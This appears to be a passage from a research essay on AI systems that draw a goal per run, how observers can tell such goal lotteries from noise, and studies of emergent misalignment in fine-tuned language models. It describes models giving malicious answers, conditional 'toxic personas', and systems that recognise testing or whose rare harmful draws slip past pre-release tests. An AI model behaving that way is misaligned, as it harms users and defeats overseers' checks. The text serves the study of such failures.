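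An observer who doesn't know the draw gives a run x the probability

ξ(x) = λ₁P₁(x) + … + λₙPₙ(x)

where Pᵢ(x) is the probability of that run under goal i. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this a Bayes mixture and points out that, since no term is negative, the sum is at least as large as any one of them. So ξ(x) ≥ λᵢPᵢ(x), and taking logarithms gives

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln Pᵢ(x) + ln(1/λᵢ)

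The left side is the observer's total loss. The first term on the right is the loss of someone who knew from the start that the system had drawn goal i. Not knowing the draw therefore adds at most ln(1/λᵢ) to the total loss. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives this bound for mixtures of data sources in general. For a fair draw between two goals, the bound is ln 2, about 0.69, however long the run is.

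The table shows how the extra loss builds up if the system draws Ana's goal and its first four choices all suit her.

| Choice | Probability of Ana's goal beforehand | Predicted probability of a choice for Ana | Loss | Loss if the observer knew the draw | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.105 | 0.588 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.198 | 0.105 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.890 | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.011 |
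| 4 | 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.107 | 0.105 | 0.001 |

Most of the observer's loss from not knowing the goal comes at the first choice. If a policy tossed a fair coin at every decision, she would lose ln 2 each time, or about 69 over 100 decisions, because nothing she saw would help her predict the next toss. With an agent that drew its goal once and always followed it, she would lose 0.69 in total. With the 10% rate of mistakes, even someone who knew the draw would lose about 32.5 on average over 100 decisions, and not knowing it would add at most 0.69.

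The bound on the observer's extra loss is higher for a rare goal. If the lottery gives a goal a 1% chance, the bound is ln 100, or about 4.6. But such a goal is seldom drawn, and her average extra loss under a 99–1 draw is at most 0.056. The bound assumes that the drawn goal is on her list and that she knows how the system behaves under it. If she gave the drawn goal a probability of zero, her loss could be arbitrarily large.

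### Goals that diverge late

The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Suppose Ana's and Ben's policies both spend 99 steps calibrating the instrument in the same way, then book the slots at step 100. Each calibration step is equally likely under both goals, so it doesn't change the odds. At step 100 the observer still gives each goal a probability of 1/2, so the whole loss of ln 2 comes from the booking, which is the one decision Ana and Ben care about.

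*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) says that this kind of forecasting aims to predict the next observation well and need not identify the true source. For 99 steps, the observer predicts perfectly without learning anything about the goal. Her long record of accurate predictions is therefore no evidence that she knows what the system will do when the goals diverge.

Small differences between the goals still provide evidence, but it accumulates slowly. Reaching odds of 729 to 1 takes about four choices on average if the system follows its goal in 90% of them, but would take about 330 if it followed its goal in only 55%.

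The observer could try to get the system to make its late choice earlier by offering it a trial booking. This works only if the system treats the trial like a real booking. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that no finite set of behavioral tests can in general single out one underlying goal if the system can recognize when it is being tested. In a goal lottery, the director can more easily check the recorded draw. She then knows which policy is in control before the first step, although she still has to know how that policy will behave.

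### One draw for a thousand copies

Suppose a network of laboratories runs 1,000 copies of the system, each with its own instrument, and Ana and Ben compete for all of them. One coin toss could set the goal for every copy, or each copy could toss its own coin. Either way, any single copy serves Ana with probability 1/2, so someone watching only one copy couldn't tell which arrangement was in use.

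The share of copies that serve Ana also averages 50% in both cases, but its spread differs greatly. With separate draws, its standard deviation is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 percentage points, and the share lies between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. With one shared draw, the share is always 0% or 100%, so its standard deviation is 50 percentage points. If the copies form equal groups that each share a draw, the number of draws determines the spread.

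| Number of draws | Copies per draw | Standard deviation of Ana's share | Chance that Ben gets no instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 points | 1/2 |
| 10 | 100 | 15.8 points | 1/1,024 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points | 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ |

An ex ante formula for fairness scores all three arrangements equally, because Ana and Ben can each expect 500 instruments. An ex post formula that penalizes inequality scores separate draws highest.

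The number of draws also determines how much a tester can learn from a sample. Suppose the lottery has a 1% chance of picking a goal that would lead the system to damage its instrument, and a tester tries 100 copies before release. She has a 63% chance of seeing the damage at least once if each copy draws separately, but only a 1% chance if all 100 share one draw. With a shared draw, she learns no more from 100 clean results than from one.

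How much the clean results reveal about the released system depends on whether it keeps the same draw. If it does, one clean copy is enough to clear all 1,000. If the system makes a new draw for all copies at release, there is still a 1% chance that every copy will damage its instrument. If each copy draws separately, about ten will. The expected number of damaged instruments is ten with either kind of new draw, but a laboratory network might cope with ten and not with 1,000.

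Testers often deal with variation by running a system more times. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports an estimate that it takes about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 percentage points on a coding benchmark, and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. Such estimates assume that the runs are independent, but runs that share a draw are not independent. A tester who knows the goals in the lottery can avoid this problem by setting the draw manually and testing each dictator policy separately.

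### Steady runs and noisy runs

When a system's behavior varies from run to run, it may be pursuing a different goal steadily in each run, or it may just be noisy. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used variation between runs to ask how AI models fail, and in particular whether they consistently pursue a wrong goal or act inconsistently. They divided a model's error on each question into two parts:

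error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. For multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, they collected 30 answers to each question, three with each of ten sets of examples in the prompt. They also ran each model 30 times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where an agent repairs software, and recorded which automated tests the repaired code passed. Finally, they collected 30 answers to each of a set of questions on safety topics, such as how the model would respond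 to being disconnected.

Across these tasks, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. This also held among samples for a single question, where the half with longer reasoning were more incoherent than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions but less consistently on the hardest ones, although that second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged, up to 32 answers, the most tested.

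Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal. But their measure gives a goal lottery the same score as a noisy system. For example, a decision might score 1 if it suits Ana, whom the tester treats as the intended user, and 0 if it suits Ben.

| System | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Chance that the next decision after one for Ben also suits Ben |
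|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fair draw per run | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| A fresh fair coin for each decision | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One draw per run, with a 1% chance of Ben's goal | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 1 |
| An independent 1% chance of a slip at each decision | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The third system fails in one run out of a hundred, and in that run it works for Ben from start to finish. Its error-incoherence is 0.99, which would normally be a sign of random accidents.

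The measure doesn't capture the difference because it is calculated separately for each question and averaged across runs. In the coding tasks, it doesn't track whether the runs that failed one test also failed others. The multiple-choice data couldn't reveal a steady goal under any measure, because each sample contains only one answer.

The trend with length doesn't settle the matter either, because it could come from noise accumulating or from two steady policies moving further apart over a long run, as Ana's and Ben's do after calibration.

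One of the paper's contributors accepted part of this point in a discussion under *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. The contributor suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure and acknowledged that they had not studied whether errors within one transcript are correlated. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues add that the method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can show about hidden goals.

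A commenter on the same post thought a model that samples an objective at random and then pursues it would be unstable, because if it lost track of what it was doing yesterday, it might sample a different goal today and achieve little. A goal lottery has this problem only with projects that need several episodes. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to randomize, so a perfect player could count as highly incoherent.

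### Measuring the same run more than once

Asking repeated questions within an episode can separate steady runs from noisy ones by showing how much of the variance lies between runs. If a system draws its goal fairly and then follows it in 90% of choices, the variance of a single decision is 0.25. Differences between runs account for 0.16 of this, or 64%, and mistakes within runs account for the other 0.09. If a policy instead tosses a fresh coin at each decision, none of the variance lies between runs.

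Most measurements of repeated runs can't make this split because they record only one result per run. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace for AI agents, differences between models accounted for 64.8% of the variation in final scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same model accounted for the other 35.2%. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) separated task difficulty from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, inconsistency accounted for about 23% to 70% of the variance, depending on the model. Neither figure shows whether a bad run followed a different plan throughout or went wrong by accident.

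Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, came closer by comparing the text of runs from 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified. With identical settings, a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then used different strategies. This looks like an early draw with lasting effects, but as with the heads of bootstrapped DQN, the strategies all serve one goal. Runs don't always diverge so much. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents run ten times on each of 19 tasks repeated their sequence of tools (a consistency score of 0.87) more reliably than details such as search terms (0.69).

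In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) measured each conversation several times. They told seven language models to play people with different levels of attention deficit symptoms, held 1,370 conversations of 18 turns, and scored the symptoms after turns 6, 12 and 18. Stable differences between conversations accounted for 5.5% of the variance in the models' own reports and 5.7% in ratings by other models. These shares are small mainly because the assigned persona explained most of the variance. Differences between conversations accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variance that remained in the self-reports, and a little under half in the ratings, after the effects of persona, model, prompt and turn were subtracted.

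So conversations with the same instructions can differ in a lasting way. The ratings probably overstate how lasting the differences are, because each rating covered the whole conversation so far, including text that had already been rated. The differences were also in reported symptoms, not goals. An experiment on goals could use the same design but replace the questionnaire with repeated choices between Ana and Ben.

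Behavior can also drift within a run. In the same experiment, ratings of the strongest personas fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale between turns 6 and 18, while the models' self-reports hardly changed. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) likewise found that models behaved more as they usually do as a dialogue went on. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a model's internal activity over 100 conversations in each of several areas. It found slight drift in coding and writing, but much more in conversations about therapy and philosophy.

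Drift weakens the observer's predictions because her earlier evidence may be about a goal that no longer controls the system. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a fresh fair draw before each decision, she can never be more than 95% sure which goal will control the next decision, no matter how many matching choices she has seen.

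## Saying what the system wants

An observer who has watched the instrument for a hundred episodes may try to say what the system wants. If she has just seen a draw for Ana, the obvious answer is that it wants Ana's project finished. From the whole record, she might instead say that it wants a weighted average of what Ana and Ben want, or that it wants whatever the draw selects, which is the draw-dependent utility U*. She might also decide that it has no goal and behaves unpredictably. Each answer implies different predictions about the bookings, so she can compare the answers by how accurate those predictions are.

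### Scoring the candidates

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure of predictive fit maximum entropy goal-directedness. Entropy is a measure of how random a policy's choices are. To score a system on a utility function U, the observer takes three steps:

1. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, she finds the most random policy that reaches it. These policies represent agents that pursue U with different degrees of skill.
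2. She picks the one that best predicts what the system does.
3. She compares its predictions with those of someone who guesses uniformly at random.

For a single choice among m options, the policies in step 1 choose option d with probability

P_β(d) = exp(βU(d)) / Σ exp(βU(d′))

where the sum covers all the options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy settles on the best option. If the system chooses d with probability π(d), its score is the highest value, over all β, of

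Σ π(d)[ln P_β(d) − ln(1/m)]

Scores are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Suppose the only options are both slots for Ana and both for Ben, and the system books Ana with probability p. Some value of β matches p exactly, so the score for Ana's goal is

ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| System | Ana's goal | Average weighted by the odds of the draw | U*, with the draw visible |
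|---|---|---|---|
| Fair lottery | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90–10 lottery in Ana's favor | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Ana's policy alone | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first two columns agree because rescaling a utility function doesn't change the score. With only two options, any average that favors Ana is a rescaled version of her goal, so the 90–10 lottery would also score 0.37 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Equal weights score 0 here, instead of the earlier 0.69, because there are no split bookings to rule out.

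The score doesn't show whether an agent tends to pursue a goal or avoid it. The 90–10 lottery also scores 0.37 for Ben's goal, because a negative β describes an agent that tends to avoid what Ben wants. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a minus sign.

U* scores ln 2, about 0.69, whatever the odds, but only if the observer's model includes the draw. If the model leaves out the draw, U* reduces to the weighted average.

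A system that scores 0 for one utility function may still have another goal. A system can also score low because its goal is easy. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a target region without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the region, the optimal policies for reaching it scored lower on that goal, because more policies could do well by accident. When they searched over many utility functions, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so behaved as if only those squares were its goal.

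### Ten choices instead of one

In a single choice, the 90–10 lottery looks exactly like an agent that always pursues Ana's goal but makes a mistake 10% of the time, because both book Ana with probability 0.9. Suppose each episode contains ten separate choices between Ana and Ben, and the noisy agent's mistakes are independent.

| Result of an episode | 90–10 lottery | Ana's goal with 10% mistakes |
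|---|---|---|
| All ten choices for Ana | 90% | 35% |
| Nine for Ana and one for Ben | 0 | 39% |
| All ten for Ben | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Score for Ana's goal over the episode | 3.68 | 3.68 |

The scores are equal even though the episodes look completely different. If Ana's utility adds up over the ten choices, the policies that represent her goal treat each choice separately, so the score depends only on how often the system sides with her. An observer who allowed for one goal per episode, drawn with 90–10 odds, would predict the lottery's choices 6.61 nats better than random guessing.

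As with repeated questions, two choices per episode are enough to tell the systems apart, because only the noisy agent ever splits its two choices, which it does in 18% of episodes. The noisy agent would have about a 4% chance of going 16 episodes without a split.

Another measure can separate the noisy agent from the lottery. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance on a task with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities, on a scale from 0 for random performance to 1 for full use. If the noisy agent can't avoid its mistakes, it scores 1 on the task of serving Ana. The 90–10 lottery scores 0.8, because its policy for Ana shows that it could have served her every time. The measure requires a separate test of capability. If the noisy agent is merely careless, it also scores 0.8.

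### How many goals would explain a policy

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't start from a particular goal. They ask whether a policy is the kind that comes from optimizing something. One version of their measure is

G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy)

The numerator is the probability of getting the policy π by drawing a reward function at random and then finding an optimal policy for it. The denominator is the probability of getting π by choosing an action at random in every situation. A policy that is optimal for unusually many reward functions has a G above 1.

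For the ten choices between Ana and Ben, suppose that rewards depend only on whose project a choice serves. Half of all such reward functions favor Ana, so the probability in the numerator of G is 1/2 for the policy of always choosing her. There are 1,024 ways to fix ten choices in advance, so the probability in the denominator is 1/1,024, and G is 512. The policy of always choosing Ben also scores 512. A policy that alternates between them scores 0, because no such reward function strictly favors it.

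This measure applies only to deterministic policies, so it can be used to score each policy in the lottery but not the lottery itself. Every episode scores as strongly goal-directed, even under a fair draw, where Ana's goal and Ben's each score 0 on the other measure. But both policies get the same score, so the measure doesn't identify which goal the agent is pursuing.

In practice, Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell policies optimized for random rewards from random policies. If the classifier gives a probability P that a policy was optimized, then G is P/(1 − P). In 10,000 small simulated environments, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. They also trained a classifier on the internal activity of the language model LLaMA-2-7B. This classifier could distinguish versions fine-tuned to predict one random token of each text from versions fine-tuned to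 predict every token, even on a new dataset. Its output is evidence about how a model was trained, but doesn't come close to identifying what the model wants.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize both measures. They argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. One difficulty is deciding how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, a system that has drawn Ana's goal may want her project finished or just want her to have the slots. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the system can affect the project only through the bookings, it will score at least as high for a goal about the bookings as for one about the project.

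For a goal lottery, the designer can answer this by looking up which utility function each policy was trained on. The criticism matters more when nobody chose the goals and an observer has to make up the list herself.

### Learning one goal from mixed episodes

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from behavior. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) states that the standard methods assume all the recorded runs have the same goal. When the runs have different goals, these methods can return a goal that none of the runs had.

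Suppose Ana always wants the instrument at 20 °C, Ben always wants it at 30 °C, and a fair draw decides between them in each episode. If an observer assumes that the system aims at one temperature with normally distributed errors, the best fit will be 25 °C, although no episode was near that temperature.

The error can be worse than a compromise. One common method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, starts with a list of features of the outcome. As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, the method searches for a policy whose average features match those in the record but which is otherwise as random as possible. The weights it assigns to the features give the inferred utility function.

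Let the features be Ana's utility and Ben's utility, and add a joint project worth 0.6 to each. A fair lottery books Ana half the time and Ben half the time, and never chooses the joint project. Because the record treats Ana and Ben alike, the method gives both features the same weight w, and the probabilities of the three options are proportional to

exp(w), exp(w) and exp(1.2w)

The joint project has the highest total utility, 1.2, but the system never chooses it. The project is less likely than the two bookings only if w is negative, and the fit keeps improving as w falls. The method therefore implies that the system wants Ana and Ben to do as badly as possible, even though every episode gave one of them the best possible result.

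If the observer rules out negative weights, the best fit is w = 0. She would then conclude that the system has no goal and expect it to choose the joint project a third of the time. If the joint project is worth only 0.4 to each person, w rises without limit, and the method returns the equally weighted sum, which does explain the lottery.

### Sorting the episodes first

As a remedy, Babeş and colleagues proposed in 2011 to sort the runs by goal while learning the goals. Their method starts with guesses for a fixed number of reward functions. It works out how likely each reward function is to have produced each run, refits each function to the runs that probably belong to it, and repeats both steps until the results settle. In 2012, Choi and Kim used a Bayesian model that also infers the number of goals. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes how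 the 2011 approach was later used to sort students by learning behavior, but notes that most such methods can't handle large, continuous descriptions of a situation.

Such a method would easily separate Ana's episodes from Ben's if each episode contained ten choices, but not if each contained only one. With one choice per episode, a 90–10 lottery would fit the record just as well as an agent that always pursues Ana's goal but sometimes errs.

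Mone and colleagues reverse the order. Their system, CoMI-IRL, first learns to represent each run so that runs with similar behavior are close together. It then groups the runs and learns a separate reward function for each group. The number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance. In their experiments with 3, 6 and 12 kinds of behavior, CoMI-IRL sorted runs and learned rewards better than an earlier method, Ess-InfoGAIL.

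However, grouping by behavior can give the wrong number of goals. Mone and colleagues count different strategies for the same task as different kinds of behavior, so a system like bootstrapped DQN, whose heads are all trained to maximize the same score, could appear to have several goals. Conversely, if Ana's and Ben's policies differ only in the last of a hundred steps, their episodes may look similar enough to fall into one group.

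*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assigns a goal to each step rather than to the whole episode, and can use earlier steps to do so. This allows the goal to change partway through. An observer could use this kind of model to check whether the system keeps its goal throughout an episode.

### Models that misbehave in some answers

The same attribution problem can arise in language models, even when nobody has designed a lottery. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned models often give harmful answers to the same question in only some samples. Such a model might have one flawed disposition that shows only some of the time, or it might draw a disposition at random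 for each conversation, or draw a new one for each answer.

The rate depends heavily on the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two older OpenAI models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. They collected 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, then asked the questions again with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

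| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers with the formatting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A lottery between a generally harmless policy and a generally harmful one can't produce this pattern, because its odds don't depend on the prompt. A lottery could still fit the pattern if the harmful policy misbehaved only when something in the prompt resembled its training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn such "conditional personas". But the table doesn't show whether a persona, once active, would last a whole conversation.

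In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found better evidence for a common disposition. They identified a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that is also active on text about morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Some reasoning models trained to give bad advice mentioned a "bad boy persona" before answering. These results show that one internal feature can influence many kinds of answer, but not that the feature stays at the same level from one answer to the next.

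Other results are evidence against a single stable character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) had four models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different characters, and asked each question ten times. After training on insecure code, a measure of how consistently models answered as the same character fell by 75% on average. It also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the instability came from fine-tuning itself. Still, insecure code had a larger effect. GPT-4o's answers to the same question differed by at least four points on a scale from 0 to 5 in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with 2 after secure code. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade and Zhou, 2026) similarly found that this kind of training fragments a model's descriptions of its own identity. Tagade and Zhou interpret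 emergent misalignment as damage to the model's usual character rather than the adoption of a coherent new one.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) compared how models behave with how they describe themselves. They fine-tuned six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on different kinds of bad advice or insecure code and asked each one 350 questions. When they took the most harmful of ten answers to each question, 65% to 97% were harmful, depending on the version. Every version had a lower rate when they took only one answer per question.

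They also asked each version whether it was more like a harmless or a harmful AI system. Three versions nearly always chose the harmful description. The other three always chose the harmless one, despite their harmful answers.

These figures allow a rough test of the simplest lottery, in which a bad draw makes every answer harmful, including the self-description. If the chance of a bad draw is q, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is

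1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

For the three versions that chose the harmful description, this figure was between 87% and 93%, which would make q about 20%. They should then have described themselves as harmful about a fifth of the time. Weckauff and colleagues recorded the most common of ten self-descriptions, so the harmful one should almost never have been recorded, but it was recorded at least 96% of the time. The simplest lottery therefore does not explain these results, although bad draws could be more common than 20% if they made only some answers harmful.

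The other three versions are less informative. The version trained on insecure code gave at least one harmful answer among the ten for 65% of questions, which implies a q of about 10%. A disposition that rare would almost never win a majority vote, so the model could appear to describe itself as harmless every time even if a bad draw controlled both its answers and its self-descriptions.

These rates can't show whether the draw happens once per conversation or once per answer, because each conversation supplied only one answer. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behavior in AI systems, continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges, though apparently not with narrowly fine-tuned models. When a model's first answer violated one of the benchmark's requirements, its next three answers also did so in 69.1%, 67.4% and 67.5% of cases, respectively. A violation in the first answer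 made later ones more likely, and the effect didn't fade over the three exchanges.

This pattern could come from a disposition that lasts for a whole conversation, but some users or subjects may also provoke violations throughout, or the model may imitate its earlier answers. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that harmful answers in a prompt made some models more broadly misaligned when the prompt presented those answers as behavior to continue rather than as evidence to consult. A model that copies its first answer can produce the pattern without a hidden draw. It behaves like the single policy that randomizes the first booking and then gives the second slot to the same person.

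The evidence so far doesn't establish that the system draws a goal once per conversation, or that it draws a new one for each answer. The rates may also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and that an apparently rapid recovery was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers.

A tester could compare the explanations by asking a fine-tuned model four unrelated questions in one conversation. Suppose the model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time when asked each question separately. If it has one disposition per conversation, about 80% of conversations should contain no misaligned answers and 20% should contain four. If it makes a fresh draw for each answer, about 41% should contain none and fewer than 1 in 500 should contain four. If misaligned answers did cluster, the tester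 could check whether the model was following its own earlier text by replacing a misaligned first answer with a harmless one and continuing the conversation.
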